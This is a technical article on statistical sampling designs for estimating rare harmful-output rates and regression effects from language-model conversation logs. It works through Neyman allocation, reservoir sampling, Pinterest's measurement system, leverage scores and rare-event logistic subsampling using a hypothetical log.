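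Morikawa and colleagues simulated a model-evaluation task with five strata and error rates from 2% to 35%. Allocating labels by variances estimated from a pilot gave squared errors up to 38 times those of the true Neyman allocation. Re-estimating the variances after every label and always choosing the stratum with the largest apparent gain gave up to 79 times, while equal allocation never exceeded 1.5 times. Their own method assigns each stratum a range of plausible variances and draws one at random from each range before choosing which stratum to label next, so it keeps sampling strata whose variances are uncertain. They also recommend a minimum quota for every stratum. Their method stayed within about 15% of the ideal. However, the lowest error rate in that simulation was about a thousand times the failure rate of our low-risk stratum, where even a thousand labels would usually include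 no failures, so the method would have nothing to adapt to.

The developer needs only a rough guess at the share of failures that the score misses, perhaps from earlier months, because *N* × *S* is close to √(*N* × number of failures) when failures are rare. A guess of 5% sends about 70% of the labels to the low-risk stratum, and a guess of 50% sends about 91%. The true share is 20%, and any split from 70% to 91% gives a standard error below 400. A developer with no basis for a guess can split the labels evenly between the two strata. This gives at most twice the smallest possible variance, by the same algebra that Yamin uses for two experimental groups.

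Evaluators of language models have begun to use these methods on test questions. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller model to answer each question ten times, sorts the questions into strata by how much the answers disagree, and estimates *S* for each stratum from that model's consistency. With 70 labels, this lowered the squared error by up to 28% compared with a uniform sample. The estimate is unbiased for any allocation that puts at least one label in each stratum. An earlier attempt to give every question its own weight did not beat uniform sampling, because questions that wrongly looked easy from the smaller model's answers received enormous weights. Strata limit this problem by averaging over many records.

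Their safeguard against giving a stratum too few labels adds 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation. This is harmless when errors are common, but it would not suit rare failures, because 0.75 is far larger than standard deviations like 0.089 and 0.0045. In the invented log, it would put only about 220 labels in the high-risk stratum and give a standard error of about 676.

### Using the full score

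Using two strata treats a score just above the threshold the same as one far above it. The developer could instead give every record its own inclusion probability. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) derives the best probabilities for a broad class of performance measures. For a rare failure rate, they are proportional to the square root of each record's chance of failing. Neyman allocation follows the same rule. High-risk turns fail 396 times as often as low-risk turns, so Neyman allocation samples them about 20 times as often (√396 ≈ 20).

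When failures are rare, sampling in proportion to risk is no more precise than uniform sampling. Let *q* be a record's chance of failing and *π* its chance of being sampled. The variance is then roughly the sum of *q*/*π* over the log. With *n* labels, *N* records and *F* expected failures, uniform sampling sets *π* = *n*/*N*, so the sum is *N* × *F* / *n*. Sampling in proportion to risk sets *π* = *n* × *q*/*F*, which gives the same sum. In the table, the row with 16,000 high-risk labels yields 128 failures instead of 2 but has the same standard error as the uniform sample.

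These calculations assume that the score gives accurate probabilities. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* found that using a model's probabilities unadjusted could lead to overconfidence, especially when the probabilities were very high or very low, and used an adjusted estimate instead. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, update the sampling probabilities as labels arrive. They designed their method for data with one positive case per million or more negatives, and proved that its estimates converge to the true value.

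### Drawing from a stream

A busy product may produce records too quickly for it to be practical to store and sort them all. *Weighted reservoir sampling* draws the sample in a single pass while keeping only *m* records in memory. *Weighted Random Sampling over Data Streams* (Efraimidis, 2010) covers several versions. In the best-known one, each record has a sampling weight *w*, which is larger for records the sample should favour. Estimation weights are instead larger for records the sample disfavours. As each record arrives, the program draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and computes the key *U*^(1/*w*). It keeps the *m* records with the largest keys so far. A record with *w* = 20 has a 20 in 21 chance of getting a larger key than a record with *w* = 1.

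*Weighted Sampling Without Replacement from Data Streams* (2015) warns that the keys require precise arithmetic. If *w* is 0.001 and *U* is 0.4, the key is about 10^(−398), which ordinary software rounds to zero. Keeping the items with the *smallest* values of −ln(*U*)/*w* gives the same sample and avoids this problem.

Inclusion probabilities are only approximately proportional to *w*, because a record can't be drawn twice. A good approximation is 1 − *e*^(−*wτ*), where *τ* is the largest key kept by the second method. If high-risk turns in the invented log had *w* = 20 and the others *w* = 1, this formula would give each high-risk turn a probability of about 3.31%, compared with 3.36% under simple proportionality. The developer has to save *τ*, because it can't be recovered from the sampled records alone.

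### Pinterest's system

Pinterest has run the measurement system of Dobi and colleagues daily for more than a year. For each item posted by users, the system computes a sampling weight

*w* = *C*^*ν* × (*s*^*γ* + *ε*),

where *C* is the number of views that day and *s* is a risk score from models that Pinterest already uses for enforcement. The exponent *ν* controls how strongly the sample favours widely viewed items, and *γ* how strongly it favours high scores. The small number *ε* is the floor. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. A developer counting chatbot turns would set *ν* to 0, because each turn counts once.

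If an item has no score, the system assigns a default, often the day's median. Each day it draws between 10,000 and 100,000 items for each policy area, using reservoir keys −ln(*U*)/*w*. A language model labels the sampled items, and its errors need separate treatment. The system then estimates the share of views that went to forbidden content, using a ratio form of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. It also stores how many views each sampled item received in each category, so it can use the same sample for every breakdown, such as by country or content age.

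Sampling by views and risk score, rather than by views alone, raised the share of forbidden items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the underlying rates confidential. The invented log shows that finding more failures doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate, so these figures are encouraging but don't establish how much precision the score added.

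Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the rules. They drew 10,000 items, repeated this 500 times for each value of *γ*, and measured the spread of the estimates. Moving from *γ* = 0 to *γ* = 1 raised the share of violating items in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% range of estimates about 46% narrower. Raising *γ* to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. At *γ* = 4, a fifth of the sample violated the rules, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as at *γ* = 1. They recommend the smallest exponent *γ* that yields enough violations.

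The best exponent depends on what the score means, so an exponent that works for one set of scores may not suit another. If the score is an accurate probability, the square-root rule makes ½ the best exponent, and an exponent of 1 is no better than uniform sampling. The scores in Pinterest's simulation are far from probabilities. An item scoring 0.2 has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of violating the rules. On that scale, an exponent of 1 only mildly favors high-scoring items.

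The collapse at *γ* = 4 also depends on the estimator. The simulation estimates total views from the sample, and a few harmless items with tiny scores and enormous estimation weights can distort that total. A rough calculation from the published distributions suggests that dividing by the true number of views would have avoided the collapse and made *γ* = 4 more precise than *γ* = 1. But the simulated score makes unusually few bad misses. Only about one in 6,000 violating items scores below 0.2, whereas the score in the invented log leaves a fifth of all failures in the low-risk group. With misses that common, a steep exponent would be dangerous under either estimator.

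Pinterest also reuses its labels. Xu and colleagues divide items into buckets by score and use the daily samples to estimate how often items in each bucket belong to a given category. For any product experiment, they multiply those rates by the share of views in each bucket, so the experiment needs no new labels. Pinterest does this for about 250 experimental groups a day. The method assumes that a bucket's rate is the same everywhere, but an experiment can change that rate. When Pinterest filtered out high-scoring items in two categories, direct labelling showed reductions of 19% and 24%, but the bucket method showed 27% and 36%.

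### Effective sample size

Dobi and colleagues monitor their weights with a measure named after the statistician Leslie Kish. With *w* now meaning the estimation weight again, the *Kish effective sample size* is

(sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²).

The effective sample size equals the number of labels if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the others combined. In the simulation, it was 43% of the number of labels at *γ* = 1, 8% at *γ* = 2 and about 1% at *γ* = 4, where 10,000 labels were equivalent to about 100.

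The formula contains no outcomes, which limits what it can reveal. For the invented log it gives:

| Design | Kish effective sample size | Expected failures in sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20,000 | 2 | 707 |
| Neyman | 16,994 | 27 | 378 |
| Even split | 10,202 | 80 | 454 |
| Even split, useless score | 10,202 | 2 | 990 |

The uniform sample has the highest possible effective sample size even though it contains only about two failures. In the last row, the score no longer predicts failure, so the 100,000 "high-risk" turns contain just 10 failures, as a random selection of that size would. The effective sample size is the same because the weights haven't changed, but the standard error has more than doubled.

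Kish's measure in effect assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcomes. With a useless score, the even split has a standard error of 990, exactly that of a uniform sample of 10,202 turns. With the working score, the even split is as precise as a uniform sample of about 48,600 turns, nearly five times the 10,202 that Kish's formula gives.

The effective sample size also failed to reveal the loss of precision in Pinterest's simulation of a deteriorating score. As the score got worse, the share of violating items in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8% and the range of estimates widened by 63%, but the effective sample size rose slightly, from 43% to 49% of the labels. The estimates remained unbiased, so they would not have revealed the problem either. Pinterest's dashboards therefore track the number of violating items as well. A developer using strata should count failures separately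 in each one, because a total of 80 can look sufficient even when every failure comes from the high-risk stratum.

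## Sampling by leverage score to estimate regression coefficients

A uniform sample of the invented log contains too few turns from very long conversations to estimate how much length raises the failure rate. Sampling by leverage score draws more of these turns because it favours records with unusual features. Researchers in numerical computing developed the method to speed up regressions on huge data sets. Nobody seems to have published an application to language-model logs, so most of this section applies general results to them.

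### What the score measures

Arrange the features in a table *X* with one row per record and one column per coefficient, including a column of ones for the baseline. Linear regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between the labels *y* and the fitted values *ŷ*. The solution is

*ŷ* = *Hy*, where *H* = *X*(*X*′*X*)^(−1)*X*′

and *X*′ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped. Statisticians call *H* the *hat matrix* because it puts the hat on *y*. A record's leverage score is its entry on the diagonal of *H*:

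*h* = *x*′(*X*′*X*)^(−1)*x*,

where *x* is the record's own list of features. The score lies between 0 and 1. As Li and Meng (2021), in *Modern Subsampling Methods for Large-Scale Least Squares Regression*, explain, it equals the change in a record's own fitted value when its label changes by one unit. No label appears in the formula, so the developer can compute every score before labelling anything.

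With conversation length as the only feature, linear regression fits each group's failure rate. A conversation's leverage score is the amount its group's fitted rate rises when its label changes from harmless to harmful. The score is 1/10,000 for a very long conversation and 1/9,990,000 for any other.

Geometrically, leverage measures how far a record lies from the centre of the data. For one feature,

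*h* = 1/*N* + (*x* − *m*)² / (sum of (*x* − *m*)² over the log),

where *N* is the number of records and *m* is the average of *x*. In the invented log, *m* is 0.001 and the sum is 9,990, so a turn from a very long conversation scores 1/10,000,000 + 0.999²/9,990, which is 1/10,000 again. With several features, the formula measures distance relative to how widely the data spread in each direction. A record can then have high leverage because of a rare combination, such as a long conversation in a language whose speakers usually write short ones.

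*Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression* (Gajjar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition based on each record's share of the sum of squared predictions. A record's leverage is the largest share it can have under any choice of coefficients. For example, if the coefficients predict 1 for the 10,000 turns in very long conversations and 0 for all others, each of those 10,000 turns has a share of 1/10,000.

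The scores always add up to the number of coefficients, *d*, provided that no feature is redundant. The sum of a matrix's diagonal (its *trace*) stays the same when the last factor of a product moves to the front, so

sum of *h* = trace of *X*(*X*′*X*)^(−1)*X*′
= trace of (*X*′*X*)^(−1)*X*′*X*
= trace of the *d* × *d* identity matrix = *d*.

The regression on the invented log has two coefficients, and each group's leverage scores add up to 1, even though one group is 999 times as large as the other.

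### From scores to a fitted regression

Ma, Mahoney and Yu (2013), in *A Statistical Perspective on Algorithmic Leveraging*, describe the standard procedure. For a log, it becomes:

1. Compute *h* for every record and set *π* = *h*/*d*, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Draw *r* records with replacement, where *π* is a record's chance of selection on each draw.
3. Label the drawn records.
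4. Multiply each drawn record's features and label by 1/√(*rπ*).
5. Run an ordinary linear regression on the rescaled records.

The rescaling in step 4 multiplies each squared error by 1/(*rπ*), the record's usual weight. For logistic regression, the developer applies the same weight to each record's term in the log-likelihood, which the fit maximises.

The original procedure has no step 3 because it assumed that every label was already available and only computing time was scarce. Gajjar and colleagues study the case where labels are hidden and expensive. They point out that you can choose all the records in advance and request their labels in parallel. This suits a team of human annotators better than a method that needs each label before choosing the next record.

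### The leverage sample of the invented log

Each group has a total leverage of 1, so half of the 20,000 draws come from each. Turns from very long conversations get a weight of 1, and all other turns get a weight of 999. Drawing with replacement wastes some draws, because it picks some long-conversation turns several times and misses about 37% of them. It would be more sensible to label all 10,000 long-conversation turns and a random 10,000 of the others.

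The sample now contains all 20 failures from very long conversations, where the uniform sample had an average of 0.04. But it contains an average of only 0.98 failures from everywhere else. The weights are equal within each group, so they cancel out of the odds ratio, which depends only on the counts:

| Failures found outside very long conversations | Chance | Estimated odds ratio (truth: 20.4) |
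|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | infinite |
| 1 | 36.8% | 20.0 |
| 2 | 18.0% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 6.7 |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 5.0 or less |

In over a third of samples, the estimated failure rate outside very long conversations is zero, so the estimate of *β* is infinite. Statistical software often prints a large finite number instead, with an enormous standard error.

Leverage sampling helps find rare conditions but not rare outcomes. Outside very long conversations, a harmful turn has the same 1 in 999 chance of selection as a harmless one. The version of leverage designed for logistic regression would not help either. It weights each record by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the record's fitted chance of failure, but every record in a group has the same *p*, so the weight cancels and the scores stay at 1/10,000 and 1/9,990,000.

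The regression estimates the difference in failure rates far more accurately than their ratio. The true difference is 0.200% − 0.010%, or about 0.190 percentage points. The first rate is exact because every long-conversation turn is labelled, and the second has a standard error of about 0.010 points, so the estimated difference has a standard error of about 5% of its value. Because the second rate is so small, even a large relative error in it barely changes the difference, though it can greatly change the ratio.

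The leverage sample is worse than a uniform one for estimating the overall failure rate. Its standard error is about 989 failures, compared with 707 for the uniform sample, because almost all the failures are in the group with a weight of 999.

### Mixed and square-root leverage

Records with very low leverage can cause trouble when they do enter the sample, because their weights are so large. Ma and colleagues therefore propose mixing leverage with uniform sampling:

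*π* = *a* × *h*/*d* + (1 − *a*)/*N*.

According to Li and Meng, the usual advice is to set *a* between 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.9, no record's weight can exceed ten times its weight in a uniform sample.

Mixing helps more when the regression has more coefficients. In a regression with a baseline, every leverage score is at least 1/*N*, so no weight can exceed *d* times the uniform one. For the invented log, *d* is 2 and the cap is 1,000, so mixing with *a* = 0.9 reduces the larger weight only from 999 to about 908. With 100 coefficients, the cap without mixing would be 50,000, and a single record with that weight could distort the fit.

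Another option is to sample in proportion to the square root of leverage. Mahoney (2020), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Sampling Estimators for Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra Algorithms*, derives this rule as the best one for a particular measure of error. Suppose that all labels are equally noisy and the aim is to minimise the total squared error in the fitted values. The part of that error due to sampling is proportional to

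sum of *h*/*π* over the log.

Uniform sampling (*π* = 1/*N*) and leverage sampling (*π* = *h*/*d*) both make the sum *d* × *N*. As with risk scores, sampling in proportion to the square root of the score does best, and in the invented log it cuts the sum by 47%. *More Efficient Estimation for Logistic Regression with Optimal Subsample* (Wang, 2018) cites earlier work in which square roots also gave a better approximation when the scores were very uneven.

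None of these rules solves the shortage of failures:

| Sampling rule | Turns from very long conversations | Expected failures there / elsewhere | Chance that one or both groups have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20 | 0.04 / 1.96 | 97% |
| Square-root leverage | 613 | 1.2 / 1.9 | 40% |
| 90% leverage, 10% uniform | 9,002 | 18 / 1.1 | 34% |
| Leverage | 10,000 | 20 / 0.98 | 37% |

The split that minimises the last column takes roughly 2,250 turns from very long conversations and still leaves the chance at about 18%. Even if the developer put all 20,000 labels outside the very long conversations, they would find an average of only two failures there, and no sampling rule based on length alone can do better.

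### Which features to use

A log offers at least three kinds of feature. Metadata includes conversation length, language, country, time of day and whether the model used tools. A classifier or clustering program can assign each conversation a topic. A neural network can summarise the text itself as an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Categories such as topics behave like the two length groups. If topic is the only feature and every record has exactly one, a record's leverage is one divided by the number of records in its topic. Leverage sampling then draws equally from every topic, however rare. With 50 topics, each would get about 400 labels. This is a reasonable way to cover unusual uses of the model, but at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 400 labels would contain an average of 0.04 failures.

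Embeddings are more awkward because long ones probably make the leverage scores in a log more even. Each score adds up contributions from many directions, and few texts are unusual in most of them. *Fast approximation of matrix coherence and statistical leverage* (Drineas, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the two extremes. In one, *d* records have a score of 1 and all the others have 0. In the other, every record has a score of *d*/*N*.

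A large embedding can also leave few draws for the condition the developer cares about. Suppose we add conversation length to a 1,000-coefficient model of the text, and the embedding's leverage scores are spread evenly across conversations, regardless of length. The total leverage is then 1,001. Very long conversations account for about 2 of that, 1 from the length coefficient and 1 as their ordinary share of the rest. They would get about 40 of the 20,000 draws instead of 10,000, hardly better than the 20 in a uniform sample.

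The log also contains too few failures to fit such a model. By the rule of thumb of at least ten events per variable, its 1,000 failures could support about 100 coefficients even if the developer labelled every turn. It makes more sense to compute leverage from a short list of conditions chosen in advance, and perhaps to use the embedding only to sort conversations into topics.

A developer who wants to keep many features can use *ridge leverage*, which replaces *X*′*X* in the formula with *X*′*X* + *λI*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is a positive number. This lowers the scores of records that stand out only in directions where the data barely vary. The sum of the scores, called the *effective dimension*, falls below *d*. Gajjar and colleagues extend the idea to cases where some coefficients have tighter known limits than others, and prove that the number of labels needed then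 depends on an effective dimension instead of *d*. They tested this on synthetic regressions and a heat-conduction problem, with numerical outcomes rather than rare yes-or-no ones.

### Computing the scores

Computing exact leverage scores takes two passes through the log, one to build the *d* × *d* matrix *X*′*X* and one to apply the formula to each record. The time grows as *N* × *d*². This is trivial for a handful of conditions, while 1,000-dimensional embeddings of ten million turns require about ten trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes. Labeling will probably cost far more than this computation.

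For larger problems, Drineas and colleagues estimate the scores faster by compressing *X* into a much smaller table of random combinations. The running time grows roughly as *N* × *d* × log *N*. With probability at least 0.8, every estimate is within a chosen percentage of the true score, although greater accuracy takes more time.

Approximate scores seem good enough in practice. *Implementing Randomized Matrix Algorithms in Parallel and Distributed Environments* (2015) reports a test that sampled 10,000 rows from a table of a million rows and 500 columns. Regressions based on approximate scores were as accurate as those based on exact scores, as long as the largest scores were not too far off. The developer should also compute the weights from the approximate scores, since those determined each record's chance of selection.

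### Closeness to the full-data fit

Theorists have proved two kinds of result about leverage sampling. One kind is design-based and compares the regression on the sample with the regression the developer would get by labelling the whole log.

Gajjar and colleagues cite a nearly optimal guarantee for linear regression. If the number of labels is some constant times *d* log *d* + *d*/*ε*, the coefficients estimated from the sample will probably give a total squared error over the whole log of at most 1 + *ε* times the smallest possible.

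This guarantee is weak when failures are rare. In the invented log, predicting zero for every turn gives a squared error of 1,000, one for each failure, while the best possible fit gives 999.86. Predicting zero everywhere therefore meets the guarantee for any *ε* above about 0.00014. Ma and colleagues also bound the error in the coefficients themselves, but that bound weakens as the features explain less of the outcome. For the invented log, guaranteeing an error no larger than the coefficients themselves would take roughly as many labels as there are records, before counting the hidden constant.

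*A Provably Accurate Randomized Sampling Algorithm for Logistic Regression* (Chowdhury and Ramuhalli, 2024) gives an error bound for logistic regression when sampling by standard leverage scores. With at least 8*d*/(*δε*²) draws, the Euclidean distance between the fitted probabilities from the sample and those from the full data is at most *ε* times the distance between the labels and the full-data probabilities. This holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

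In the invented log, the full-data probabilities are at a distance of about 31.6 from the labels but only 0.37 from a set of zeros. The formula requires about 1.2 million draws to rule out the all-zero answer with 90% confidence. Chowdhury and Ramuhalli tested their method on data in which 20% to 50% of outcomes were positive, where the guarantee is much more informative. Their proof also appears to assume that the difference between the two sets of probabilities is a linear combination of the features, which is true for a single yes-or-no feature but not in general.

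Other researchers aim for a *coreset*, a small weighted sample whose loss (here the negative log-likelihood, which the regression minimises) is within a factor of 1 ± *ε* of the full data's loss for every choice of coefficients. In *On Coresets for Logistic Regression*, Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues (2018) proved that some data sets have no coreset much smaller than the data themselves. They measured how hard a data set is to compress with a number, *μ*. Each choice of coefficients gives a ratio, which is the sum of the sizes of the predicted log odds that point towards the correct label divided by the same sum for those that point towards the wrong label. The largest such ratio is *μ*.

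Rare failures make *μ* large. A model that always predicts "harmless" is right 9,999 times for each time it is wrong, so *μ* is at least 9,999. For the model that includes conversation length, *μ* is about 10,200.

The number of records needed has fallen as the theory improved. Munteanu and colleagues mixed uniform sampling with sampling by the square root of the leverage score. *Coresets for Classification* (2021) used Lewis weights, which are related to leverage scores but suited to absolute rather than squared values. This lowered the requirement to about *μ*²*d*/*ε*² records, and in experiments it often did far better than uniform sampling. A 2024 result on sensitivity sampling lowered the requirement further, to about *μd*/*ε*². Dexter, Drineas and Khanna (2024) proved in *The Space Complexity of Approximating Logistic Loss* that little further improvement is possible when *μ* is small.

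Even the best of these bounds requires a sample far larger than the log. In the invented log, a model that gave conversation length no effect would have a loss only 0.4% above the minimum. Setting *ε* to 0.004 makes *μd*/*ε*² more than a billion, a hundred times the size of the log. These are worst-case bounds, and real samples can do better, but a developer can't cite them as evidence that a sample of 20,000 measures the effect of length.

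The newest logistic results add a penalty for large coefficients, which removes *μ* from the formula. *Optimal Dimension-Free Sampling for Regularized Classification* (Alishahi, Munteanu and colleagues, 2026) proves that about *k*/*ε*² records are enough when the penalty is the sum of squared coefficients divided by *k*, however many features there are. If all feature vectors have a similar, limited length, as normalised embeddings do, uniform sampling achieves this without leverage scores. But *k* must be large when harmful outputs are rare. A baseline rate as low as 1 in 10,000 needs a large negative coefficient, and *k* must be at least about 93,000 to keep the penalty from exceeding the loss at the true coefficients.

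### Precision about the true coefficient

The second kind of result concerns the coefficient in the process that generated the log. Estimating it is a model-based problem, so even a fit to the full data has some error. Li and Meng split the variance of a linear regression fitted to a sample into the variance that would remain if every record had a label and the extra variance due to sampling, which is the only part that better sampling can reduce.

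Ma and colleagues found that neither leverage sampling nor uniform sampling is always more precise in this sense, although leverage sampling has better worst-case guarantees for approximating the full-data fit. Which is more precise depends partly on what the developer wants to estimate. The two had the same total error in the fitted values, but leverage sampling can be much more precise for the coefficient on a rare condition. If all labels in the invented log were equally noisy, the sampling variance of the length coefficient in a linear regression would be about 250 times smaller with leverage sampling than with uniform sampling.

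Whether to weight the regression also depends on what the developer wants to estimate. In simulations where the linear model was correct, Ma and colleagues found that sampling by leverage and then fitting without weights typically estimated the true coefficients with less bias and variance than the weighted fit. If the model is wrong, for example because risk rises steeply only after the hundredth turn, the unweighted fit describes the oversampled records more than the full log. The weighted fit still approximates the regression on the full log, so it is safer for a developer who doubts the model.

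These comparisons assume equally noisy labels, which yes-or-no outcomes don't have. When failures are rare, the variance of an estimated log odds ratio is roughly one divided by the number of failures in one group, plus one divided by the number in the other. The leverage sample has plenty of failures in the first group and about one in the second, so the second term accounts for most of the variance. *Subdata Selection for Measurement-Constrained Linear Regression under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that the best sampling probabilities for logistic regression need not be proportional to leverage. Wang describes optimal probabilities that depend on the outcomes as well as the features.

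## Sampling with outcomes or risk scores for rare-failure regression

The leverage sample contained many turns from very long conversations but only about one failure from anywhere else. If the developer knew which turns were failures, they could keep all 1,000, add a modest sample of harmless turns, and estimate the effect of length almost as precisely as from the whole log. Developers don't know this at the start, but the ideal design shows which records are worth labelling, and a judge or a risk score can partly substitute for the missing knowledge.

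### Why precision depends on the failures

With a single yes-or-no condition, there are four counts: failures and harmless turns, each with and without the condition. The variance of the estimated log odds ratio is approximately the sum of one divided by each count. For the whole invented log, that is

1/20 + 1/980 + 1/9,980 + 1/9,989,020 ≈ 0.051,

so the standard error is about 0.23. The 20 failures in very long conversations account for 98% of the variance. The ten million harmless turns account for about 0.2%, so another ten million would hardly help.

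Wang's rare-events theorem extends this to regressions with several features. It assumes that records are independent, the logistic model is correct and extreme feature values are very unlikely. As the log grows, the coefficients in *β* stay fixed and the baseline *α* falls towards minus infinity, so failures become rarer, but slowly enough that their number still grows without limit. The error in the estimated coefficients then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of failures, however many records there are.

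In Wang's simulations, the data sets grew from 1,000 to 1,000,000 records while the average number of events grew only from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the slope estimate fell about ninefold, which is close to the eightfold growth in events and far below the thousandfold growth in records.

Keeping *β* fixed means that no condition can make failure common. Wang's example is phoning while driving, which makes a crash much more likely but still improbable. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) gives a counterexample. Few people may have COVID-19 at a given time, but someone who lives with an infected relative has a high chance of catching it. A prompt that defeats a chatbot's safety training half the time would break the assumption in the same way. Harmless replies to that prompt would be no more common than harmful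 ones, and just as informative.

### Keeping every failure

The theorem suggests keeping every failure and discarding most of the harmless turns. Suppose the developer keeps all 1,000 failures and 20,000 harmless turns:

| Harmless turns kept | Number from very long conversations | Standard error of the log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,999,000 | 9,980 | 0.23 |
| 20,000 drawn uniformly | about 20 | 0.32 |
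| 20,000 drawn by leverage | nearly all 9,980 | 0.23 |

The uniform draw keeps 20 harmless turns per failure overall, but in very long conversations it leaves only about 20 harmless turns to compare with 20 failures. The variance from that group therefore doubles, from 1/20 to 1/20 + 1/20. Wang's formulas contain a general version of this factor, 1 + *ce*^(*βx*), where *c* is *e*^*α* divided by the share of harmless turns kept, and *ce*^(*βx*) is the ratio of failures to kept harmless turns at a given value of *x*. Wang proves that sampling loses no precision in large samples if the kept harmless turns greatly outnumber the failures, but in a log of limited size this has to hold within each important condition too.

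The sample already includes the failures and is short only of harmless turns with a rare feature. Leverage sampling is useful here because it is good at finding those turns.

Some machine-learning practitioners instead balance their data by duplicating the rare events. This adds no information, and Wang shows that it raises the variance of the weighted estimate by up to 25% when the number of extra copies of each event is drawn from a Poisson distribution.

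### Weighting or shifting the intercept

A sample that keeps every failure but only some harmless turns greatly exaggerates the failure rate. If the developer keeps each harmless turn with the same probability *π*₀, they can correct for this in two ways.

Two methods recover the baseline for the whole log. The first gives each harmless turn a weight of 1/*π*₀ and each failure a weight of 1. The second fits the regression without weights and then adds ln(*π*₀) to the baseline. This works because keeping a random fraction *π*₀ of the harmless turns multiplies the odds of failure by 1/*π*₀ at every value of *x*, which raises all the log odds by the same amount and does not change *β*. In the invented log, *π*₀ is about 0.002 and ln(*π*₀) is −6.21. The unweighted fit gives a baseline of about −3.02, and adding −6.21 gives −9.23, the value for the whole log.

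With one yes-or-no feature, both corrections give exactly the same odds ratio. They differ when a feature takes many values, such as the number of turns so far. Wang proves that, in large samples, the shifted estimate is never less precise than the weighted one. For one of Wang's simulation settings, with a normally distributed feature and a slope of 1, the formulas give these variances for the slope, relative to a fit on all the data:

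| Non-events kept per event | Weighted | Intercept shift |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.2 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| About 12 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The weighted fit counts each kept harmless turn hundreds of times, so a single turn with an unusual feature value can change the slope a lot. The shifted fit counts each turn only once, but it relies on the logistic model being right, so weighting is again the safer choice for a developer who doubts the model.

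Weighting can also be better when combining estimates from many samples. Li, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, copied all the events to every computer in a network, divided the non-events among the computers and averaged the resulting estimates. In large samples, the averaged weighted estimate was as precise as a fit to the full data, but the averaged unweighted estimate was less precise if each computer had too few non-events.

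### Optimal subsampling with a pilot

Wang, Zhu and Ma (2017), in *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression*, asked which sampling probabilities would bring the coefficients from a weighted sample closest to those from the full data. The answer is to make a record's probability proportional to

|*y* − *p*| × ‖*M*^(−1)*x*‖,

where *p* is the record's fitted chance of failure, *M* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*)*xx*′ over the log, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The first factor measures how surprising the outcome is. It is nearly 1 for a failure and nearly 0 for a harmless turn that the model expected to be harmless. The second measures how far a record with those features can move the coefficients, so it plays a similar role to leverage. Their product is approximately the record's influence on the fit.

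Wang later showed how to target a single coefficient by replacing the vector's norm with the size of the relevant entry. Applied to the length coefficient in the invented log, this rule gives a quarter of the draws to each of four groups: 20 failures in very long conversations, 980 failures elsewhere, 9,980 harmless turns in very long conversations and 9,989,020 harmless turns elsewhere. Drawing the same 20 failures thousands of times would be pointless, so the design in the last row of the first table keeps every failure once and splits the remaining draws evenly between the two harmless groups.

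The formula contains *p*, which depends on the coefficients the developer wants to estimate. Wang, Zhu and Ma therefore use two steps:

1. Draw a small pilot sample and fit the regression to it.
2. Use the pilot coefficients to calculate *p* and *M*, draw the main sample with the resulting probabilities, and fit a weighted regression.

Weighting partly undoes the benefit of this design, because the most informative records get the smallest weights. In a later paper, Wang removes the weights. At any given *x*, the main sample includes failures with probability proportional to 1 − *p* and harmless records with probability proportional to *p*, so the log odds of failure in the sample equal the true log odds minus the pilot's predicted log odds. An unweighted fit therefore estimates the true coefficients minus the pilot's, and adding the pilot's coefficients back gives an estimate of the true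 ones. If the logistic model is correct, this works in large samples even when the pilot estimate is wrong.

### Choosing among the harmless records

According to Agassi, Keret and Gorfine (2024), in *Mastering Rare Event Analysis*, the two-step method works well for balanced data but is less effective when one outcome is very rare. Wang, Zhang and Wang adapted it by keeping all the positive records and sampling only the negative ones, with probability proportional to

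*p* × ‖*M*^(−1)*x*‖.

This sampling favours harmless records that looked likely to be failures. A harmless reply to a request for poison gives the regression more information than a harmless reply about pasta.

Because the sampling probability *π* varies from record to record, a single shift of the intercept can't correct for it. In the leverage design for the invented log, an uncorrected fit would give an odds ratio of about 0.02, which would make very long conversations look 50 times safer than the rest. Wang, Zhang and Wang instead add −ln(*π*) to each record's log odds while fitting the model. Very small probabilities do less damage this way than under weighting. If *π* falls from 0.002 to 0.00002, a record's weight rises from 500 to 50,000, but −ln(*π*) rises only from 6.2 to 10.8. They prove that, if the model is correct, this estimator has the smallest large-sample variance in a broad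 class that includes the weighted estimator.

They tested the method on more than 300 billion records of whether users clicked on ads, with about 80 non-clicks for every click. To save computation, they dropped the feature norm from the formula and sampled in proportion to *p* alone. Models trained on these samples predicted clicks better than models trained on uniform samples of non-clicks. Setting a moderate floor on the sampling probabilities, so that the sample mixed easy and difficult non-clicks, gave the best results.

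### How many harmless records to keep

Agassi and colleagues choose the sample size by *relative efficiency*, the variance of the estimate from the sample divided by the variance from the full data. They plot this ratio against the number of sampled non-events and pick a number at which the remaining loss of efficiency seems acceptable.

The developer would need about 192,000 uniformly drawn harmless turns to bring the variance for the invented log within 10% of the full-log value. If half of them came from very long conversations, about 770 would be enough. Adding more would help very little, because the 20 failures limit the precision.

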